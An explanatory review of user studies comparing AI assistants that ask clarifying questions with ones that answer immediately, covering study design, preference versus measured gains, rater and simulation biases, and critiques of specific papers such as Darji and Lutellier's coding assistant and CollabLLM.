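# User studies of AI assistants that ask clarifying questions: preference, perceived helpfulness and measured gains

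## What is being compared, and how such a study is designed

An AI assistant asks a clarifying question to learn something the user's request left out, either before or alongside its answer. Researchers compare clarifying systems, which ask such questions when a request is unclear, with non-clarifying systems, which answer the request as given. They mostly ask people which system they prefer and how helpful each one was, and sometimes also measure what people achieved with each.

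### One request, handled twice

Glean's *Clarifying questions*, a documentation page for a workplace assistant, gives the example of a user who types "Create a customer-ready presentation about our AI assistant capabilities."

A system that doesn't ask clarifying questions starts work at once. Given a one-sentence request for a presentation, it has to assume an audience, say technical buyers, and it delivers a finished deck some minutes later. If the assumption is right, the user has nothing more to explain, but if the meeting is a first call with executives, the user has to notice the mismatch, explain it and wait again.

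Glean's assistant asks two questions before it starts drafting: which narrative to build on, and whether to write for a first call with executives, a mix of business and technical buyers, or a technical deep dive. The user can click an option, type another answer, or press Skip to let the assistant use its defaults. Answering takes perhaps half a minute and should bring the first draft closer to what the user wants, but that time is wasted if the request already made the audience clear or the user has no preference about the narrative.

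Glean justifies the delay by the time a wrong guess would waste. A wrong chat answer can be corrected in seconds with another message, while a bad presentation wastes minutes each time. So the assistant asks before it drafts documents or takes actions, and answers factual questions straight away. Glean is describing its own product here and gives no figures. Some wrong guesses do more harm than wasting minutes. A since-replaced version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

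The trade-off has a simple mathematical form. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as a difference:

value of a question = (expected utility of the best result once the answer is known) − (expected utility of the best result without it)

Suppose a user requests a slide deck whose audience is equally likely to be executives or technical buyers. The deck is worth 10 to the user if it fits the audience and 2 if it doesn't. Guessing yields 6 on average and asking yields 10, so the question is worth 4, minus the bother of answering it. If the request already makes executives 95% likely, guessing yields 9.6, and asking adds at most 0.4, which may well be less than the bother. A study will therefore favour asking if all its requests are badly incomplete, and answering immediately if most are clear.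 Readers can easily miss that the mix of requests is a design choice.

Results also depend on which questions the assistant asks. M R and colleagues hid between one and fifteen details of an image description from a small open model, and let it question a simulated user, a second language model that knew the full description. The small model included 14.8% of the hidden details in its final description when it asked nothing, and 27.7% when it asked one question per hidden detail. After training on which questions are useful, it included 78.2% with the same number of questions. The training therefore added about four times as many percentage points as asking questions without it had. Most people would be less patient than a simulated user that answers everything, but a trial of one clarifying system still can't show how well clarifying questions work in general.

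### Why requests leave things out

People are often right to leave details out of a prompt. M R and colleagues observe that a complete description of an image would have to be as large as the image, so a good prompt gives only the essentials. Problems arise when a prompt omits something essential. In their example, a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more, but the user may not think to mention the catalogue.

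Other users could not supply the missing information if they tried. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, an assistant that searches in many steps and then writes a long report with citations. They took 203 cases in which a researcher had reworded a request after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of them, the last version added information. The first version lacked limits of scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these cases, the precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The sample is only three people, and because every case involved a rewording, the figures show what people leave out but not how often they do it. Some of the additions may also have come from reading the first answer,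 in which case no clarifying question could have drawn them out beforehand.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a request can be unclear. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, and anyone can see the competing readings in the text. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but omits facts needed to solve it. For example, a question about a safe dose might leave out the patient's weight. Underspecification is harder to catch because users rarely know what information the model lacks, and the model can assume the missing facts and still sound confident.

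The effect of an unclear instruction depends on which part is unclear. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions, an unclear goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, though some of those agents had stopped to request information. Unclear context made agents process about 66,600 more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, with no gain in success. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with the constraints by 73.0. This last result should concern anyone who relies on user ratings, because the work is finished and looks fine, so a user who doesn't check it has no reason to rate it lower.

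Linguists and psychologists had an account of incomplete requests long before AI assistants existed. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers no only after that. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan has not succeeded in asking the question until Barbara has shown that she understood it. They use "grounding" to mean the joint work in which speaker and listener try to reach the shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often say something rough and let the listener help finish it. On this account, a short request is a normal way to begin, and the speaker relies on the listener to ask when necessary, but only until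 the listener understands well enough for the purpose at hand.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often each side sought clarification in logs of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. The models did so in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, that person also sought clarification in only 2% of turns, which weakens the contrast. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models, but in only 3% with the human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues warn that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks in these collections differ.

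Assistants on the market now ask clarifying questions more readily. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions to confirm the user's goals before it begins a long piece of research. Anthropic gives developers building on its Claude models a tool, AskUserQuestion, that lets Claude ask the user one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on Anthropic's usage data.

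### Who judges, and what the judge sees

The person who needed help is the natural judge of an assistant's question and answer, because only that person knows whether the question asked about something that mattered and whether the answer fits. But such people are slow to recruit, each brings a different request, and researchers usually cannot check whether their judgment of the answer is correct.

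The cheaper choice is to use outside raters, who judge an output or a conversation without having had the need behind it. They can get through hundreds of conversations, but they have to imagine what the user wanted, and they never do the work of answering. They therefore miss part of a question's benefit and most of the effort it requires. Nobody can say in general which omission is larger, so a reader cannot simply adjust an outside rater's verdict up or down.

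Many experiments take a middle course and assign the participant a need. M R and colleagues showed people a photograph and asked them to get an assistant to recreate it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing earbuds for daily cycling that let in ambient sound, charge by USB-C and can be returned after opening. They left matters of taste to the participant. The researchers then know what a correct answer must contain and can score it, but participants don't have to live with their decisions.

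The material a judge sees matters as much as who the judge is. Some studies collect ratings of the clarifying question alone. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, used questions from the Bing search engine that people had labelled good, fair or bad. Such labels can help developers write better questions, but they don't measure whether the eventual answer improved. A judge who sees only the final answer can't account for the effort that went into getting it. A judge who reads the whole conversation can assess both, but only as a reader and not as the person who took part.

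Even when participants use the assistant directly, a clarifying system differs from the system it is compared with both in asking questions and in using the replies to shape its answers. People may like the better-fitting answers, or they may like being asked. Zheng and colleagues say that they study the two together. To separate these effects, a researcher would need a third group whose assistant asks questions but ignores the replies, or one that receives equally well-fitted answers without any questions.

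### One system per person, or both

Each person uses or judges both systems in a within-participants design, but only one in a between-participants design, where the researcher compares groups.

M R and colleagues used a within-participants design. Their 76 participants each recreated six images, three with the original model and three with the trained one, in random order. With the trained model, people matched the images better, after fewer questions and in less time. Both versions asked questions, so the study compared good and poor asking and did not test whether asking is better than answering at once. Because each person rates both systems in this design, a generous rater is generous to both. It also needs fewer people. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data of 73 studies of computer interfaces. Those with a within-participants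 design averaged 19 participants, compared with 51 for those with a between-participants design.

A drawback of having each participant use both systems is that the first can affect their experience of the second. An order effect is a difference in results caused by which system a person used first. Someone who has just answered two questions about budget and dates may write a fuller request to the next assistant, which makes a non-clarifying system look better than it would have on its own. Randomising the order spreads such effects over both systems, but it does not cancel a carry-over that runs in only one direction, as this one probably does.

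A demand effect occurs when participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. If two assistants visibly differ only in whether they ask questions, most people can guess what the study is about. A between-participants design, in which each person sees only one version, hides the study's purpose better. Zheng and colleagues used this design, splitting 180 people into two equal groups. They left any mention of errors out of the instructions, and they asked for usefulness ratings only after each participant had decided whether to use the response. In both groups, the interface showed about ten seconds of simulated searching and planning before the response, so that neither assistant seemed to do less work.

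A novelty effect is a reaction to a feature's newness that fades with use. Users may find an assistant's questions attentive at first but tire of them after the first few dozen. The median participant in Zheng and colleagues' study finished in 17 minutes, which is ordinary for an online experiment but far too short to show whether this happens.

### Choosing between two systems, or scoring each

In a pairwise preference, a person sees two systems or outputs, side by side or one after the other, and chooses between them. In a separate rating, a person scores one system on its own. Pairwise choices pick up small differences, since people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either. But they don't measure how large the difference is, so nearly everyone can prefer one system because of the same trivial advantage. Separate ratings can show that both systems were good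 or that both were poor, but people use the scale differently, so one person may give a 5 out of 7 where another would give a 6.

A pairwise study also needs a rule for counting participants who have no preference. If 40 of 100 people prefer the clarifying system, 20 prefer the other and 40 have no preference, the clarifying system's share is 40% if ties stay in the total, 67% if they are dropped and 60% if they are split evenly. It also comes out at about 60% if the questionnaire has no "no preference" option and the indifferent people pick at random. A preference percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled.

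The wording of a rating matters just as much, because "helpful" can mean several things. A response can contain useful information but be hard to evaluate, and an assistant can make people feel understood while being wrong. Zheng and colleagues used separate items for usefulness, mental demand, satisfaction and feeling understood, all on seven-point scales. A study that includes only one of these items has not measured the others, even if its abstract uses a broader term.

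### Four quantities that reports merge

The claim "Users found the assistant 30% faster" could be based on what people expected, what they remembered or what was timed with a stopwatch. A forecast is what people say a tool will do for them before they use it. Perceived helpfulness is how helpful they say it was, usually on a rating scale. A retrospective estimate is a figure they put on that help afterwards, such as minutes saved. Preference is which system they would choose. A measured gain is a change in time, accuracy or another outcome that the researcher must record under both conditions, because a questionnaire can't supply it.

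| What the study records | Sample item or record |
|---|---|
| Forecast | How many minutes do you expect this assistant to save you? (invented example) |
| Retrospective estimate | How many minutes did this assistant save you? (invented example) |
| Perceived helpfulness: usefulness | "This response gave me useful information for deciding on a final plan" (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Perceived helpfulness: satisfaction | "I was satisfied with this assistant" (Zheng and colleagues) |
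| Perceived helpfulness: feeling understood | "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Perceived effort | "How mentally demanding was it to evaluate this response?" (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Perceived speed | "how quickly did the system let you finish your tasks" (Hornbæk and Law) |
| Preference | Which assistant would you rather use for this task: the first, the second, or no preference? (invented example) |
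| Measured gain | No item: minutes on the clock, errors found, or similarity to a target image, with each system |

Preference, perceived helpfulness and measured gains can differ without anyone being mistaken. A person may sensibly prefer a slower assistant because it is less tiring to use, so that preference is not evidence that the assistant is faster.

Usability researchers distinguished preference from performance long before language models. Bailey (1993) urged designers to keep the two apart and to work on one or the other, since there is seldom time for both. In *Measuring usability* (1994), Nielsen and Levy likewise distinguished subjective measures of how much users like a system from objective measures of how capable they are with it. They compared the two across 57 studies and, according to Hornbæk and Law's summary, found that users preferred the system they performed best with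 in about three quarters of cases.

Hornbæk and Law's own analysis gives less support for measuring preference alone. They calculated how closely the measures were correlated for individual people and tasks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with satisfaction averaged 0.20 for efficiency (mostly task time) and 0.16 for effectiveness (mostly error rates). These results are compatible with those of Nielsen and Levy, who counted which system did better on each measure. The better-liked system can usually be the faster one even though a single person's rating is a very weak predictor of that person's time.

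Users' answers to direct questions about their performance did not correlate much better with measured performance. The average correlation between task time and perceived speed was 0.30 across five studies, and the average between measured and perceived accuracy was 0.22 across six. Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish either from zero, though with so few studies a moderate relation could still exist. Their data come from papers published from 2003 to 2005, mainly on pointing devices, navigation and search screens, and they obtained usable data for only 19% of the studies they sought it from.

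## A coding assistant judged by people who read finished conversations

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) tested a programming assistant by showing people two finished conversations and asking which was better. On most criteria, about four in five ratings favoured the conversations in which the assistant had asked a clarifying question. This kind of test is inexpensive, but the raters were all outsiders with no use for the code.

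### From a vague prompt to an answer

Darji and Lutellier's example of a vague prompt is a JavaScript function named fetchUserData, with a comment where the code for fetching the data should be. A programmer who submits it probably wants that code. Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small open model from Google, explained in English what the function does instead of writing the code.

Their assistant first passes each prompt to a classifier, a small language model that they trained to grade the clarity of prompts on a four-point scale. If the prompt is clear, an unmodified copy of Gemma answers it. If it is vague, it goes to another copy, which Darji and Lutellier fine-tuned on examples of asking clarifying questions. After the user replies, the classifier grades the whole conversation, and the assistant keeps asking questions until the classifier accepts the request as clear or the exchange reaches a set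 limit. Given the fetchUserData prompt, the assistant asked which data the function should return and how it should handle a failed request for data. The user in the example answered only the first question, and Gemma wrote the code.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training data, which consisted of 4,161 graded prompts for the classifier and 9,969 prompts with matching questions for the fine-tuned copy of Gemma. Darji and Lutellier had also collected real requests from GitHub discussion threads, but these were noisy and made the model worse. For their first study, they generated the test prompts with GPT-4o-mini and the same template, then checked by hand that each one lacked necessary detail. They therefore tested the fine-tuned model on prompts much like its training data, and real programmers' prompts may differ more from that data.

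### Two rounds of ratings

In the first study, raters compared clarifying questions without any answers. The fine-tuned model and ordinary Gemma each wrote questions for 100 vague prompts. The raters were computing science undergraduates who worked as research assistants and had two to four years of coding experience. Each read ten pairs and scored every pair from 1 (strongly prefer ordinary Gemma's questions) to 5 (strongly prefer the fine-tuned model's), with 3 for no difference. One criterion, "immediate editability", was how easily a person could rewrite the prompt using the question alone.

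The second study compared whole conversations. Ten undergraduate research assistants each read only five pairs, 50 in all, because chat histories take longer to read. One history in each pair contained the vague prompt, the clarifying question, a reply and the final answer. The other contained only the prompt and ordinary Gemma's immediate answer. "Faithfulness" here meant how well the answer supplied steps or code that would achieve what the user wanted.

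| What raters compared | Criterion | Ratings favouring Darji and Lutellier's system | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (100 pairs) | Precision and focus | 68% | 3.9 |
| Questions | Immediate editability | 53% | 3.55 |
| Questions | Contextual fit | 45% | 3.56 |
| Whole conversations (50 pairs) | Precision and focus | 82% | 4.4 |
| Whole conversations | Contextual fit | 78% | 4.3 |
| Whole conversations | Faithfulness | 80% | 4.4 |
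| Whole conversations | Correctness | 66% | 4.3 (printed as a median) |

Darji and Lutellier report inconsistent effect sizes for the first study. They use Cohen's d, here the mean score's distance from the neutral 3 divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They first report a medium effect for precision (0.61) and small effects for the other two criteria (between 0.3 and 0.5). A paragraph later, and again in their summary of the study, they call all the effects large (above 0.8).

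The published figures limit how large the effect can be. For editability, 53% of scores were above 3 and 20% were below it, with a mean of 3.55. Whole-number scores that fit those figures can't give a d above about 0.53. For contextual fit, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.56. So the summary's larger claim overstates the effect for those two criteria.

The second study's effects are much bigger, with d above 1.2 on every criterion. It also contains a slip. Darji and Lutellier give the median correctness score as 4.3, but the median of 50 whole-number scores is always a whole or a half number. No rater found the immediate answer more correct, so the 17 ratings that didn't favour the clarifying pipeline on correctness were all 3s. If 4.3 is really the mean, at least 30 of the other 33 were 5s. In that case, nearly every rating showed either no difference in correctness or a very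 big one. That would make sense if ordinary Gemma often explained code when it should have written some, as it did with fetchUserData. The study scored correctness by these readers' judgement and did not run tests on the code.

### A language model answered the questions

In the second study, a larger language model played the user and answered the clarifying questions. The clarifying pipeline therefore received a stronger model's account of what the code should do, while ordinary Gemma did not. The ratings can't show how much of the preference came from that extra information.

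Darji and Lutellier's study had no third arm in which ordinary Gemma received the same details at the start, so we can't calculate how much of the possible gain their assistant achieved by asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included such a comparison on 100 tasks based on paid software jobs, using tests instead of raters. GPT-5.6 Luna, a far stronger model than Gemma, completed 6% of the tasks from the incomplete request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore achieved a little over 60% of the gain from having the full requirements.

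The simulated client in that experiment also answered from a fixed set of requirements taken from the real job, and a separate supervising agent checked each reply. The model playing the user in Darji and Lutellier's study had no real user's intentions to draw on, so its reply determined what the user wanted. The rater then read that reply and scored two answers, only one of which took it into account. If the reply asked for name, email and id fields, an immediate answer that returned a different but sensible set of fields would look wrong.

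Darji and Lutellier defend simulating users' replies as a way to scale the study and spare the raters work. They add that raters scored the questions separately from the final answers. Those scores do show that the questions were decent, but not how people would have replied. Darji and Lutellier also argue that simulated replies are probably worse than real ones, because the model may not know what the user intended, which would suggest that the study underrates their assistant. This argument would work if raters had compared the answers with a real user's wishes. But raters saw only the conversation, where the model's reply was the fullest statement of those wishes, so they had little basis for judging it wrong.

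Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same airline and retail customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more details, and the agent serving them succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with people. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and the agent's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%.

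Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to coding, and there is some contrary evidence. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated reply can look like a programmer's and still be more complete than most programmers would bother to write. M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, which their simulated user was not designed to do. The simulated replies probably make Darji and Lutellier's assistant look better than real ones would, though nobody has measured by how much.

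### Costs that the raters did not bear

The fine-tuned model took an average of 133 seconds to write its questions. The raters read finished conversations, so they didn't experience this delay, but a programmer would have had to wait for the questions, write a reply and then wait again for the answer. The delay was partly due to hardware, since Darji and Lutellier ran the model on the free tier of Google's Colaboratory service. A commercial product would be much faster.

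Waiting also doesn't always lower ratings. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each reply. People with the 2-second version rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, and participants often interpreted a longer pause as deliberation. Still, 133 seconds is more than six times the longest wait in that experiment, where long waits already frustrated some people.

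Every test prompt was vague, so the study also left out the cases where a question is a nuisance. Darji and Lutellier call needless questions "low-cost" and say they do little damage to the answer. But their classifier was right only 73% of the time, so it could prompt many needless questions when most prompts are clear. Suppose it catches 71% of vague prompts, the recall they report, and wrongly flags 27% of clear ones, an assumed rate. If 20 of a programmer's 100 prompts are vague, the assistant would ask about 14 of those and about 22 of the 80 clear ones. Most of its questions would then be needless, and at 133 seconds each, the needless ones would add about 49 minutes of waiting.

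More recent work on coding agents tries to avoid needless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that screens an agent's possible questions and keeps those about choices that matter to the program. It leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work, so how much a needless question burdens a programmer is still a guess in this work too.

### Fifty ratings from ten readers

Darji and Lutellier randomised the order of the two conversations in each pair, so a preference for whichever came first can't explain the result. But a demand effect still could, because only one conversation in each pair contained a clarifying question, and the raters, who were research assistants in computing, could easily guess which system the researchers had built.

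Such guesses can matter a great deal. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, showed people in Bangalore the same video on two identical phones. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the phone whose video player the interviewer claimed to be developing. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of functionally identical systems, and up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". Nobody told Darji and Lutellier's raters which system was new, so any such effect on them was probably smaller. Their first study largely avoids the problem because both sides of each pair were questions.

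Readers of transcripts also struggle to judge each criterion separately. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers score 200 conversations about films on 18 criteria. Many of the scores, including those for accuracy, usefulness and ease of use, rose and fell together, which psychologists call a halo effect. Darji and Lutellier's 82%, 78% and 80% may likewise reflect a single overall impression.

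Outside raters can also miss differences that participants notice. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) gave outside raters transcripts of conversations with four chatbots. The raters clearly distinguished only one chatbot from the rest, while the participants' own ratings had shown finer differences. The chatbots were designed to show empathy, which is hard to judge from outside. Müller and colleagues found readers more consistent on accuracy and usefulness than on rapport, so the problem may be smaller in a study of code.

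The number of raters matters as well as their point of view. Fifty ratings from ten people carry less information than fifty ratings from fifty people. One rater may simply like conversations with questions in them and favour the clarifying system every time, so that person's fifth rating adds little to the first four. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of a result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which comes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

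design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

B is the number of ratings per person. The within-rater correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between raters. Darji and Lutellier don't report it, so I assume 0.3. With five ratings each, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, and the 50 ratings carry as much information as about 50/2.2 ≈ 23 independent ones. That number could range from 10, if each rater gave the same score every time, to 50, if the raters did not differ from one another at all.

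The preference for the clarifying pipeline holds after this correction. The margin of error on the 82% for precision would grow from about 11 percentage points with 50 independent ratings to about 16 with 23, which still leaves the figure well above half. The correction affects the first study more, because each person rated ten pairs. Its design effect would be 3.7, making its 100 ratings equivalent to about 27 independent ones. With so few, an effect between 0.3 and 0.5 may well not be statistically significant, so the advantages in editability and contextual fit are less certain than the reported p-values below 0.001 suggest.

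Giving each pair to a single rater was defensible. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) explains that, when a study compares systems with a fixed number of judgements, having each rater judge different documents yields more information than having several raters judge the same ones, provided the analysis allows for differences between raters. But this design leaves no way to tell how often two of Darji and Lutellier's raters would have agreed about the same pair.

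### When a study of this kind is worth running

The design works well as a low-effort test before a live trial. If readers had preferred the immediate answers even though they didn't have to answer the clarifying questions themselves, Darji and Lutellier would have had good reason to stop there. Their actual result is a reason to continue, since it suggests that a very small model can ask a relevant question and that another copy of it can use the reply. Outside raters are also useful for choosing between two models that both ask questions, because the raters can't identify the new system just by seeing that it asked one. To learn whether programmers would want the assistant, Darji and Lutellier would have to let them try it with their own prompts, including clear ones, and wait for its questions.

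## Preference labels given before or after a question is answered

Darji and Lutellier's raters saw the clarifying question, the reply to it and the final answer before they chose. The annotators whose choices train AI assistants usually see less. In the standard procedure, they read a conversation up to the user's latest message and rank several candidate responses, and the developer trains the model to write responses like the preferred ones. These rankings are single-turn preference labels, because they cover only the next response. If one candidate is an answer and another is a clarifying question, the annotator has to compare them without seeing the answer that the question would lead to.

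Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that these labels explain why chat models of the time rarely asked questions. They proposed labeling a question by the answers it leads to.

### Why a direct answer tends to win

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the example of a user who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, without saying whether they mean the men's or the women's team. A reply with the men's total looks complete, and an annotator who was also thinking of the men's team has no reason to mark it down. A reply that asks which team the user means contains no total, so to rate it fairly, the annotator has to imagine the user's response and guess whether the model would then answer correctly. An annotator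 who never noticed that the user could mean either team will probably find the clarifying question pointless.

Each label that prefers an answer over a clarifying question makes the model more likely to answer similar requests and less likely to ask about them. Annotators never see what a question would have led to, so their labels can't distinguish questions that would have helped from those that would have wasted the user's time. The model can therefore learn to favor answers in general, even if it can tell which requests are ambiguous.

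Zhang, Knox and Choi offered this as speculation, but *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows the same bias in one example. A simulated user requested a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote code that also put everything in lower case and dropped common words, which the user had not requested. Another model first asked which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A language model that judged only the immediate reply preferred the code, which turned out to be wrong. When the score also covered two or three further simulated turns, the questions scored much higher. The judge's instructions assign 0.2 out of 1 to a reply that "lacks key information to solve the problem", which describes almost any reply that only asks a question. Human annotators don't necessarily follow such a rule, but developers usually ask them which reply is more helpful.

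### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a request has two readings, one held by 60% of users and the other by 40%. Count 1 for each user who gets the right answer and 0 for each who doesn't, and let c be the cost to a user of answering one question, on the same scale. The average results are:

guess the common reading: 0.6

ask first: 1 − c

Asking is better than not asking when c, the penalty for asking, is below 0.4. At c = 0.1, asking yields 0.9 and not asking yields 0.6. At c = 0.5, asking yields only 0.5. These figures assume that every user who replies then gets the right answer. If only 80% do, asking yields 0.8 − c and is better only when c is below 0.2.

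If 100 of these users act as annotators and label only the first reply, 60 see a correct answer next to a clarifying question alone and choose the answer. Even if the other 40 all choose the question, the answer wins 60 to 40. The result is the same whether c is 0.01 or 0.9, because no annotator has had to answer a question, so c doesn't affect the labels.

Even if the annotators could reply and see the final answer, they would still vote 60 to 40 for the guess. Sixty of them would get the same correct answer either way, and would sensibly prefer not to be asked a question. The result changes only if the label is based on how many people each reply serves, which is 60 for the guess and 100 for the question, minus the burden of asking.

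### Labelling a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's procedure does count the people served. It has seven steps:

1. The researchers take a factual question to which annotators have given several different correct answers. Each answer stands for one simulated user who wants it.
2. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each clarifying question, a second model, which knows the answer each simulated user wants, writes that user's reply.
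4. A third model reads the request, the clarifying question and the reply, and gives a final answer.
5. Each clarifying question scores the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share it satisfies without any exchange.
6. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
7. The researchers train the model to make the higher-scoring replies more probable.

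Human annotators could follow the same procedure by answering the questions themselves, but all the experiments used simulated users. The procedure accounts for the user's effort only through its tie rule, so in the 60/40 example it would label the question as preferred even at c = 0.5, where guessing is better.

The questions came from NQ-Open and AmbigQA. NQ-Open is a collection of real Google searches with answers that up to five annotators found in Wikipedia. AmbigQA marks which of these questions are ambiguous and adds answers for their other readings. The test set had 788 questions with one answer and 1,172 ambiguous questions with an average of 3.7 answers. The score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

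| System | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks; no preference labels | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks; single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks; labels based on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask; labels based on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels based on final answers beat single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The advantage was larger on questions with only one answer (6.7 to 7.3 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5.0), which is unexpected for a method meant to resolve ambiguity. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the answers, and although the researchers threw out replies that stated them, the remaining replies could still contain useful hints.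 A real person who doesn't know the answer can't give such hints, so the benefit to real users is probably smaller.

The comparison also doesn't test the original suspicion that single-turn labels discourage assistants from asking clarifying questions. The single-turn labels in the table came from an existing scoring model that ranked clarifying questions only against one another, not against direct answers. The result suggests that such labels are a poor way to pick good questions.

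Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder than asking a good one. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from choosing at random. A separately trained classifier reached 59.0%. The model did better, at 61.9% against 55.4%, on a measure that also depends on whether its direct answer would have been correct.

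### Putting a price on the question

Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments are now history. The models were small, they could ask only one question, and they couldn't cover both readings in a single reply. Later researchers kept the principle of judging a reply by what follows it, and Berant and colleagues added the missing price:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

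Here α serves the same purpose as c. The β term allows a third choice, answering both readings. In the 60/40 example, that also serves everyone, and it is better than asking a question when the extra words bother the user less than the question would.

On AmbigQA, Berant and colleagues raised α, the penalty for asking a question, from 0 to 20 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. Their trained model, based on Google's Gemma 2, asked a question in 55% of conversations at the lowest penalty and 18% at the highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties only in its prompt, asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should, going from 34% to 22%.

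Work from autumn 2026 also favours training over prompting, and shows that training can reduce a model's reluctance to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help, so they reward the decision to ask and the content of the question separately. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, both vague and clear.

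### CollabLLM's user study

Wu and colleagues then tested their method with people. They had trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, by simulating how conversations might continue after each candidate reply and scoring those conversations. The score combined task success, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

They then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant chose a topic, wrote short notes on it, and held at least eight exchanges with one of three unnamed assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions, or the trained model, CollabLLM. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants rated the interaction every three exchanges,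 then rated the document and the whole interaction at the end.

Users rated CollabLLM's documents 8.50 on average, and 56.9% rated their document "very good" (9 to 10), compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. That figure matches the gap between the two percentages, so it appears to be a percentage-point difference in document ratings, not a 17.6% rise in a satisfaction score. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give the gap a margin of error of about 18 points and put it on the edge of statistical significance.

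The study measured a gain in time, with CollabLLM's users spending 10.4% less than the original model's users and 15.6% less than the prompted model's. These figures imply that the prompted model's users took about 6% longer than the original model's. One user of the prompted model complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Asking questions did not save time by itself, and CollabLLM's time saving may have come partly from shorter replies, since its training penalised length and every user had to complete eight exchanges.

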